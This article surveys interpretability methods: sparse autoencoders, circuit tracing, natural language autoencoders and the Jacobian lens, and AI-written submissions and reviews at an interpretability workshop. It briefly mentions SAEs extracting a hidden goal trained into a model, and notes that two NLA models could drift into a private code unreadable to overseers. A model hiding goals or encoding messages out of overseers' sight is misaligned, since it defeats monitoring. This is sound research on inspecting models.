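An SAE can fail a practical test and still describe a model correctly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI examined the description itself. They trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 features, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the initial weights, differed. If the model has one true set of features and SAEs find it, both SAEs should learn the same features.

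Features have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with one in the other to maximize the average similarity. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for the same direction and close to 0 for two random directions in a space this large. They ran the pairing once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

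"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in the random seed used to initialize them. In one comparison, two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its closest available match in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who finds no deception feature in one SAE therefore can't conclude that the model has no concept of deception. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up a model's activations.

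Earlier studies had reported that more than 90% of features were shared between seeds in GPT-2, but with smaller SAEs of the older ReLU type. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU than with the newer TopK type, and less with larger dictionaries. Longer training increased the overlap, but more data may not eliminate the differences between seeds. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs that behave alike do not necessarily have the same features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes a more consistent alternative called sparse coding, an older technique that searches for the best few features for each activation instead of using a trained encoder.

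### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A second test is whether an SAE's features come from the language model at all. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One of the random versions was the checkpoint that EleutherAI saved before training began. The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE and then test the descriptions, much as Cunningham and colleagues did with GPT-4.

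The Bristol group found that in the larger models, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Anthropic made the same comparison in *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023 and found that the scores differed. But that model had only one layer, and the Bristol group also found a clearer difference in small models.

The group's control experiment suggests an explanation. A random network still gives each token a fixed starting vector, so "lion" looks much the same every time it appears, and an SAE can find a feature for "lion" even though the network is untrained. When the researchers replaced these vectors with fresh noise each time a token appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

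They then measured how many different tokens each feature responds to, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract, while in random models it generally stayed low. SAEs do therefore find something in trained models that random ones lack, but the usual scores don't detect it. The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new one puts the blame more squarely on the scores.

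In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), from Russian institutions including HSE University, randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and, in one version, let each feature's direction move only slightly from its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These restricted SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for recognising concepts (0.69 against 0.72).

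They also matched normal SAEs (0.73 against 0.72) in a test of precise editing, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

However, the features can move more than "slightly". If r is the random starting direction and t is a useful direction at right angles to it, a feature may move to 0.8r + 0.6t, which has a cosine of 0.6 with t. The SAE can therefore still learn a good deal. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The score for recognising concepts hardly changed, which makes it the least informative of the tests. With over 70,000 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

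In the same study, Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. They invented 3,200 features, mixed about 20 at a time into activations of 100 numbers each, and trained four types of SAE on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

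The artificial activations were more crowded than real ones. Twenty active features shared 100 dimensions, compared with 160 in 2,304 for a typical SAE in the study's tests on Gemma, so the recovery rates could be lower than they would be on real activations. One of the three weak types was Matryoshka, which Smith and colleagues had highlighted as a promising improvement. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

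### Better ways to choose features

The first replies to AxBench concerned steering. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue that researchers had been picking features by the text that activates them, and should instead pick them by how they change the model's output. With features chosen this way, SAEs closed most of the gap with the better methods.

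In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) of the Technical University of Denmark replaced the automatic descriptions with labels based on users' tags. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They kept the 50 best matches, chose a steering strength for each, and scored the steered answers in the same way as AxBench. On several forums, SAEs scored far above their original 0.14 to 0.19 for that model and came close to the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had reported, but prompting still scored higher.

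The two replies differ on the cause of the problem. Arad and colleagues found that the text that activates a feature is a poor guide to whether the feature will steer well. Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered features by their effect on output, but their results were only modestly worse without this step.

Neither reply fully answers AxBench. Wu and colleagues chose the concepts first and then tested each method on them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen began with the features that had the clearest labels. They have good evidence that some SAE features control what their labels describe, but someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept still can't be sure that the SAE has a feature for it.

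Other researchers are trying to choose features more systematically. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the feature with the best statistical score is often not the best one to use alone, and adds related features to it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how strongly a feature needs to be pushed from the SAE's weights alone. The closeness of its neighbours' directions partly predicted this, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value, but the prediction weakened in deep layers.

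### Searching for unknown concepts

Nearly all the practical tests above start with a concept that someone has already named, such as harmful intent or baseball. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that this is the wrong use for SAEs, because a researcher who can name a concept can collect examples of it and train a classifier. SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for. For instance, a hospital that wants to know what in its patients' notes predicts a bad outcome could look through the SAE features associated with that outcome and find a factor it hadn't considered.

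Google DeepMind now holds much the same view. It credits SAEs and closely related tools with discovering that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place, and with extracting a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. But it recommends building a dataset once researchers know what they want to study. It notes one exception, a study in which SAEs made better classifiers for personal information, though not when all the data were in English.

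The strongest remaining argument for SAEs is that they can find concepts researchers didn't know to look for, but this is also the hardest to test. Simple methods can also work when the concept is unknown. Kantamneni and colleagues found accidental patterns in their datasets by training an ordinary classifier and looking at the text it responded to most strongly, although they needed labelled data to train it.

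The hidden-goal experiment came closer to a fair test of discovery, because the investigators did not know the goal in advance. But they had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a good search tool could have helped them find it. Similar experiments without those documents, in which some teams use SAEs and others don't, would be more convincing than a list of discoveries.

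### How independent the checks were

Criticism of SAEs came from company researchers as well as outsiders. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies, both from 2024, in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task. In one, Chaudhary and Geiger found that SAE features separated geographical facts less well than ordinary neurons did. Geiger later co-authored AxBench. In the other, Farrell, Lau and Conmy found SAEs worse than existing methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons from a model. Conmy also helped build Gemma Scope at Google DeepMind.

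AxBench and the studies from EleutherAI and Bristol followed in January 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues' paper in February, and Google DeepMind's results in March. The February paper's first authors were at MIT, but they did the work in a training programme under Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Nanda and Rajamanoharan are co-authors.

The outside results influenced Google DeepMind. Smith and colleagues write that their own experiment would not have been enough to change their priorities, and they cite the work of Wu, Kantamneni, Farrell and their co-authors as part of the reason for the change. The company's December post in turn urges academics to adopt its new approach.

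These tests took little computing power compared with training the suites they examined. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about 12 hours on one A100, and Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on a consumer graphics card. The researchers were limited more by what companies had published. Google released SAEs for Gemma 2 27B but no list of what their features meant, so the largest Gemma model AxBench tested was the 9B. Jørgensen and Hansen could not find out whether Gemma Scope's training text included Stack Exchange.

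Paulo and Belrose learned only from private correspondence that Google DeepMind had started every SAE in Gemma Scope from the same random seed. The shared seed probably helped another group that had reported matching features between neighbouring layers. Outsiders can't run any of these tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, the closed model on which Anthropic reported some of the best-known SAE results.

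## Circuit tracing and later company methods on open models

An SAE can suggest that a model has the concept of Texas at some layer, but it doesn't show what the model does with that concept next. Circuit tracing tries to show this by producing a graph of the features that are active on one prompt, with arrows for how much each contributes to the others and to the answer. Building on outside work, Anthropic published the best-known version in March 2025 with results on Claude, a closed model. Nine weeks later, anyone could run the method on small open models.

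### Transcoders before Anthropic's results

MLPs are the hardest parts of a model to trace a computation through. A typical SAE feature is spread over many neurons, so to learn how a feature before an MLP affects one after it, a researcher has to account for how all those neurons respond, and the result holds only for the prompt tested. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) avoided this problem by replacing the MLP with a transcoder. Dunefsky was at Yale and Chlenski at Columbia. Other researchers, including some at Anthropic, had suggested transcoders earlier but had not explored them.

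A transcoder has the same structure as an early SAE, but it takes the MLP's input x and learns to produce the MLP's output instead of x itself. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and zᵢ is the strength of feature i. The benefit is that features in different layers now connect by simple arithmetic. If feature i writes in the direction dᵢ and a later feature j responds to the direction eⱼ, then at the same word

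contribution of i to j = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ).

Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and writes in the direction (0.5, 0.2), and a later "say Austin" feature responds to the direction (0.6, 1.0). The dot product of the two directions is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.5, so "Texas" contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to "say Austin". If a "capital" feature contributes another 1.5 and "say Austin" activates at 3 or above, the total of 3.5 is enough to activate it. Without "Texas", it would receive only 1.5 and stay inactive.

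Only zᵢ depends on the prompt. The other factor comes from the weights, so researchers can calculate it once and apply it to any prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues used a similar calculation to find which tokens most directly activate one early feature in GPT-2. The top tokens included "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", so the feature probably detects Polish and similar surnames.

They also mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 SAE features from the same layer of Pythia 410M and judged each one without knowing its source. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, which is no real difference.

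A larger comparison from EleutherAI in January 2025, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose), favoured transcoders more clearly. It tested models of up to about 2 billion weights and added a "skip connection" to the transcoders, a linear map that runs alongside the features so that they have to account for less of the output. In Gemma 2 2B, replacing an MLP's output with a skip transcoder's raised the model's loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for an SAE. A language model also matched feature descriptions to highlighted words more accurately for skip transcoders (84.6%) than for SAEs (80.5%). The loss is the better evidence, because Heap and colleagues found that scores based on descriptions can be almost as high for untrained networks. Paulo and colleagues advised researchers to stop training SAEs on MLP outputs and switch to transcoders.

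### How Anthropic builds and prunes the graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, published Anthropic's method on 27 March 2025. They describe the core logic of their graph as "essentially the same" as that of Dunefsky and colleagues. Their main change was the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The estimated MLP output at layer l is

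ŷₗ = Σ Wₖ→ₗ aₖ, summed over all layers k up to l,

where aₖ is the list of feature strengths at layer k. A concept that the model uses through several layers then needs only one feature, which makes the graph shorter. The disadvantage is size, since each feature needs a separate set of output weights for every layer it can write to.

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a "replacement model" that imperfectly copies the original. For Anthropic's 18-layer test model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time, on prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The researchers therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt they study. They keep the attention patterns that the original computed and add back whatever the transcoder missed as "error nodes". The corrected model gives exactly the original's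 output, and its features affect one another only through contributions like the one in the Texas example.

The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes and arrows by their direct and indirect influence on the output and discard the weakest. This typically removes 90% of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. A person then has to work out what the hundreds of remaining nodes mean and group similar ones.

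The method takes attention patterns as given, so the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. The replacement model could also reach the same answer as the original model in a different way. Researchers check for this by changing features in the original model and seeing whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In Anthropic's tests, the effects mostly matched the predictions. A companion paper used the method for ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, covering behaviours such as planning and multi-step reasoning.

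### From Dallas to Austin in Gemma

One of those investigations used the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could answer "Austin" because it has memorised that Dallas and Austin go together, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features. Their graph contained a group of Texas features between Dallas and Austin. They then traced the same question about Oakland and found a matching group for California.

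To test the graph, they reran the Dallas prompt and, in layers 16 to 21, multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. The table gives the five most likely next tokens, taken from a chart that words the prompt slightly differently.

| Before | Probability | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | Sacramento | 0.303 |
| not | 0.077 | San | 0.112 |
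| the | 0.053 | Austin | 0.087 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not | 0.077 |
| Fort | 0.036 | the | 0.041 |

The model gave California's capital, rather than a confused answer or the name of a large Californian city, so the rest of the computation seems to have worked as usual on a different state. However, the intervention used ten times the normal strength, so it is good evidence that these features can determine the answer, but weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on them.

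Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, describes a further test of the same question that suppressed one step at a time. Suppressing the "capital" features made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the Texas features made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. There would be little reason to expect these two different mistakes if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Lin considers this strong evidence for the circuit but not proof.

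Hanna and colleagues also reproduced a finding about languages. Gemma continues "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" with "baloncesto", and the graph had separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When they reversed the Spanish features, the model continued in English, but its continuation, "basket for the Boston Celtics", was poor English and factually wrong.

A graph that shows a clear intermediate step, like Texas, is more trustworthy than one that shows none. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful...*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a week-long project, tested cross-layer transcoders on a toy network whose workings were known. The transcoders could turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps that gave the same answers, and the usual sparsity penalties encouraged this. So a graph that goes straight from question to answer doesn't show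 that the model memorised the answer.

### What others replicated

Anthropic released the software on 29 May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it as Anthropic Fellows, mentored by two Anthropic researchers. Hanna was at the University of Amsterdam and had worked with Tigges on the Pythia circuit study. The public release applied Anthropic's method to Google's Gemma, and the first Gemma graphs used transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope.

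The release covered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. By November 2025 the tool also supported Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open tools for this kind of work had only handled models of up to about 2 billion. It runs on either TransformerLens or NNsight, and Gemma 2 2B fits on Google Colab's free GPUs.

EleutherAI published its own circuit-tracing library, and the start-up Goodfire reimplemented the method for GPT-2 Small. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from June 2025, used a task whose mechanism Hanna and others had explained in 2023. The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and the model should continue with a number above 11. The 2023 study had found neurons that favour later years and suppress earlier ones, with a cutoff that depends on the starting year.

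Goodfire's transcoder also had features that favour large numbers, but the most influential one depended little on the starting year. It could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. The transcoder may have divided one general comparison into many narrow rules. However, Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, while the 2023 study used many, so the two analyses may have identified different parts of the same mechanism.

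In August 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research reviewed the results together. The opening part of their review, *The Circuits Research Landscape* by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, reports that several groups had reproduced many of the original findings, and that the graphs generally made sense, though some parts were missing or uninterpretable. But the open models were small, so their behaviours were often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and work on larger models was still under way. Nobody had yet used open models to reproduce an extension that also explains attention.

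In the review, four teams also compared eleven kinds of transcoder. Cross-layer transcoders beat single-layer ones even with the same number of weights, as Anthropic had found. In January, Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI had expected skip transcoders to be better for tracing circuits because of their lower error. In GPT-2, skip transcoders did have lower error, but they generally produced worse graphs, with more of the influence on the output coming from error nodes. The results for Llama 3.2 1B were more mixed. Paulo and Shabalin were among those who reported these findings.

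Lindsey and colleagues also describe a limitation that fits Goodfire's results. Earlier research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead contain features that act like lookup-table entries for particular combinations of inputs. A graph can show how the model computed 57 + 39 without showing how it adds in general. In many other cases, error nodes make up so much of the graph that researchers can't follow the important steps.

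Outsiders have since worked on some of these problems. In April 2026 Neuronpedia launched circuit tracing with attention, using a method from Fudan University's OpenMOSS team. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes an independent attempt to automate the slow work of grouping features. The method worked on short factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B, but its author had not yet confirmed the groups by intervention.

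### Neuronpedia

The circuit tracer reached most people through Neuronpedia, a free website for exploring the internals of models. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded a privacy start-up, created the site. It lists Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic, Manifund and others as supporters. Most of these are not AI companies, but Anthropic, one of the companies whose methods the site promotes, helps fund it.

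The site holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data, and visitors can search over 50 million features and other directions. Its code has been open source since March 2025. The home page lists 40 models, including 18 Gemma models from Google and 12 Qwen models from Alibaba. Only three of the 40 are fully open: two versions of Olmo 3 and the smallest Pythia.

Users don't need a graphics processor. They type a prompt into the website, and Neuronpedia's servers run the model and return the graph. Users can click on a feature to see the text that most activates it, group features into steps, and suppress a step to see the new answer. By August 2025 people had generated over 7,000 graphs this way. Prompts were limited to 64 tokens at the time, which is enough for the Dallas question but not for a conversation. Researchers who write code can use an API instead.

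Neuronpedia has also become the usual place for Anthropic to demonstrate its newer methods on open models. In June 2026, Neuronpedia announced HeadVis, an Anthropic tool for browsing more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models, on its blog, *The Residual Stream*. In August, it used the blog to introduce interp-engine, its own software for running experiments quickly and in a standard form.

### Natural language autoencoders

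A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains a model's activations in sentences, whereas an SAE produces a list of features that someone still has to interpret. Anthropic published the NLA method on 7 May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues).

An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average of

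‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

where V is the verbaliser and R the reconstructor. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, writing several descriptions of the same activation and receiving a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. The score is

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean),

so 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The NLAs in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

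This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so two copies of a model could develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while their scores improved. The researchers now first train both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and add a penalty for straying too far from ordinary text. An outside group that follows the published recipe would therefore start with text from a closed model.

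In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written the next one, the NLA's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and turned the original and edited texts back into activations. They added the difference to Claude's activations. The model often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead, but the edit succeeded only about half the time.

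NLAs also produce false claims. For example, a description of a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Such errors usually fit the passage's general theme, and claims that recur over several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Readers can easily check claims about the text, but false claims about a model's unstated reasoning are much harder to catch.

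Along with the paper, Anthropic published its code and a set of trained NLAs for open models. A comment in the Hacker News thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists the models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia hosts the NLAs for the two largest. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) gives the standard limit for Neuronpedia's API as 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens. At that limit of 1,920 tokens an hour, a 10,000-token conversation would take more than five hours.

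Training a new NLA is expensive but possible for a university. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71. Andy Xu, an outside contributor, trained an NLA for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Neuronpedia found this NLA surprisingly usable for simple concepts but could not reproduce the poetry result with it. The small model may not plan its rhymes, or its NLA may be too weak to detect the planning.

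Lin and Chanin gave the verbaliser the direction of an SAE feature instead of an activation, which the method was not designed for, and it sometimes wrote a reasonable label. If this proves reliable, it could be used to label the large published dictionaries with little compute. They stressed that they had not tested it properly and did not know why it worked, and they invited others to find out.

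### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs much less computation than NLAs, which take days to train on many processors. It improves on the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026) dates the J-lens's publication to 6 July 2026 and names Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and Jack Lindsey among the researchers.

A model normally turns its final activation into a score for each possible next token by multiplying it by a matrix U. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activation hₗ at an earlier layer, to see which words the model seems to be considering at that point. This assumes that early and late layers represent a word in the same direction. The J-lens corrects for changes in direction along the way. Leaving out some rescaling, the two calculations are

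logit lens: U hₗ

J-lens: U Jₗ hₗ.

Jₗ is a Jacobian, a matrix of how much each number in a late layer changes when a number in layer l changes slightly. Suppose a model represents "spider" as (0, 1) in an early layer and (1, 0) in the last one, and U's vector for "spider" is also (1, 0). The logit lens multiplies (0, 1) by (1, 0) and gets 0. If the layers in between turn (0, 1) into (1, 0), Jₗ does the same, and the J-lens gets 1.

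For the question "how many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", Neuronpedia's J-lens for Qwen ranked "spiders" first, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Anthropic's researchers argue that such unspoken words form a "global workspace", a term from a theory of human consciousness. The lens can be useful whether or not that comparison is right. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, on LessWrong, calls the lens a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens and points out that it finds the concepts a model is using but not how the model computes them.

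Fitting a lens takes little text, which helps to explain how quickly the method spread. The script on one outsider's *jacobian lens* page on Hugging Face uses 100 passages of at most 128 tokens each, or at most 12,800 tokens in total, while each SAE in the first Gemma Scope took at least 4 billion. Within days of the launch, Neuronpedia had added 10 more models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss families, and it offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest with 70 billion weights. In October it announced an improved version, the J++ lens.

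Attempts to reproduce the findings have had mixed results. Anthropic published comments on the paper by outside experts, including Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) and Nanda, who works for Google DeepMind. Nanda's comments include a replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an outsider's unsuccessful attempt. GPT-2 is small and old, so the failure may reflect the model's limitations more than a flaw in the lens, but it is a reason to check the method on each new model before relying on it.

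### Which way methods travel

The table sets out the history of SAEs and the three methods in this section.

| Method | Earlier or parallel outside work | Anthropic's publication | Available for open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs for language models | Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | October 2023 | September 2023 |
| Circuit tracing | Dunefsky and colleagues, June 2024 | March 2025 | May 2025 |
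| NLAs | A 2023 proposal by Roger and Greenblatt; a parallel version by Chalnev | May 2026 | May 2026 |
| Jacobian lens | The logit lens, 2020 | July 2026 | July 2026 |

All four methods have outside precursors, and Anthropic produced the version of the last three that people now use. It is harder to say where a method began. Dunefsky and colleagues took up an idea that Anthropic researchers had already mentioned, and Kit Fraser-Taliente invented NLAs as an Anthropic Fellow, so he is hard to classify as an insider or an outsider. Some researchers have also moved from outside work to Anthropic's. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the outside SAE paper, co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*, and Subhash Kantamneni, who led the critical tests of SAEs at MIT, is now a lead author on Anthropic's NLA paper.

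Neuronpedia's catalogue gives a somewhat broader picture of methods than four well-known successes, which are not a fair sample. Seven of its nine featured releases come from Anthropic, its Fellows or Google DeepMind. The other two are Fudan's work on attention and a benchmark for SAEs. Most of the 26 other releases come from universities, nonprofits or individuals, and many of these are SAEs for additional models. This suggests that companies supply most of the prominent new methods, while outsiders test them and extend them to more models. Neuronpedia's partnership with Anthropic may partly explain which releases it features.

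The wait between publication and public use has fallen from nine weeks for circuit tracing to almost nothing for NLAs and the J-lens. The wait is longer if measured from Anthropic's first use. Anthropic was already using NLAs when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, while outsiders had to wait for the paper.

Goodfire published its own implementation of the method on GPT-2 eleven weeks after Anthropic's paper and only two weeks after the official software came out. This suggests that outsiders depend more on the published description than on the code. A capable group can rebuild a method that a company has explained, at least for a small model.

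## Growth and AI-written papers at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

Open weights, shared software and published dictionaries have made it easier to start an interpretability project outside a company. The field's growth is reflected in submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, a one-day event held alongside ICML or NeurIPS, two of the largest machine learning conferences. The workshop received 143 submissions in July 2024, 320 in December 2025 and 801 in July 2026. But AI-generated writing became more common over the same period, so the number of submissions is a poor guide to the amount of sound research.

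### Three editions in two years

*Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024) announced the first edition as the first academic workshop on the subject, and called it "a lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy. Submissions have since grown faster and faster. If they grow by a factor g over m months, they double every

m × ln 2 / ln g months.

Submissions to the workshop grew by a factor of 2.24 between the first and second editions, which were about 16 months apart, so submissions doubled every 14 months. They grew by a factor of 2.50 between the second and third editions, which were only seven months apart, giving a doubling time of about five months. The major AI conferences have also grown roughly exponentially, so rapid growth alone does not make interpretability unusual.

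A change in the rules may account for some of the increase. In 2024, the workshop allowed papers under review elsewhere but not papers already accepted by a peer-reviewed conference or journal (ICML, 2024). The 2026 call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, welcomed papers already accepted to ICML's main conference, so the workshop's count overlaps with counts of conference papers.

The 2025 workshop attracted over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. Most of the organisers have come from outside the frontier developers. Of the seven in 2024, Neel Nanda worked at Google DeepMind and Mor Geva combined a post at Tel Aviv University with a visiting one at Google. NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025) page lists 13 organisers, two with posts at Google DeepMind and one who had founded a start-up. By contrast,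 two of the three keynote speakers in 2025 came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### More authors, and more papers from each

In August 2026 the workshop's programme chairs published an analysis of the submissions. They had read hundreds of abstracts and sometimes could not tell what a paper was claiming even after three readings.

Single-author papers rose from about 13 in 2024 (about 9% of submissions) to about 190 in 2026 (24%), which accounts for roughly a quarter of the workshop's total growth. The share of papers by someone who was first author on more than one submission rose from about 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. But a few prolific people can't explain most of the increase, because 81% of the 2026 papers came from people who were first author only once. The number of different first authors must therefore have grown about fivefold.

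The chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector, to estimate how much of the writing was AI-generated. They followed the method that NeurIPS (2026) had applied to its 969 position papers, 273 of which it found to contain substantial AI writing. Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability is above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged.

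Over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop singled out as its best, had less than a quarter of their text flagged. Scores were higher in the lower tiers and highest among rejected papers. Single-author papers and papers by repeat first authors contained more flagged text than average.

The chairs rejected 59 of the 801 papers before review. They used Pangram to find abstracts that looked heavily AI-generated, and a second check to find invented references. A chair then looked at every paper that either check flagged, and they rejected only those with incomprehensible abstracts or egregious fabrications. The rejected papers scored high on Pangram partly because the chairs had used it to look for them. The comparison among reviewed papers is fairer, although some reviewers may have marked a paper down just because it sounded AI-written.

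Other reviewers may have used a chatbot. Almost every review in 2024 read as human-written, but in 2026 Pangram flagged half of the reviews as at least partly AI-generated and 17% as entirely AI-generated. Heavily AI-generated papers received an average score of 3.82 from AI-generated reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones. To check whether this was because the two kinds of review covered different papers, the chairs looked at 24 papers that had both. The AI-generated reviews of those papers gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. Acceptance is therefore also an imperfect measure of quality.

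### What a text detector can and cannot show

Pangram is a language model fine-tuned to classify text (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026, *Seeing in Pangram Space*). *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026) explains how Pangram's developers make its training data. They start with texts by people and have a language model write new ones on the same topics. They also have it edit parts of the originals, so that Pangram learns to recognise mixed authorship.

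Detection errors are probably a minor problem. Pangram's developers report that it wrongly flags human writing in 0.0041% of cases and misses 0.34% of AI text. Independent tests of an earlier version also found error rates near zero. If that false-positive rate of 0.0041% applied to each window, 801 human-written papers of 20 windows each would contain fewer than one false flag on average. The company supplied free credits for the chairs' analysis, but the independent tests make that less of a concern.

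Even a correct flag reveals little about the research. A student could spend six months on careful experiments and still score 100% because Claude turned her notes into a paper. A paper could also score 0% because a person wrote the text himself, even if an AI agent chose the question, ran the experiments and misread the results. Ronacher points out that people who use a language model as a writing assistant often find that Pangram labels their posts entirely AI-generated, though they don't see the posts that way. Such help is especially useful to researchers whose first language isn't English.

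Interpretability may be unusually easy to automate. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) calls it "a dream problem for research agents", because the experiments run entirely on computers and interventions can test the findings. An agent can download a Pythia model, train a sparse autoencoder and draft a paper without special equipment. In Tan's view, the bottleneck had shifted by 2025 from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. His tool, MechEvalAgent, checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments can be repeated, and whether its findings generalise.

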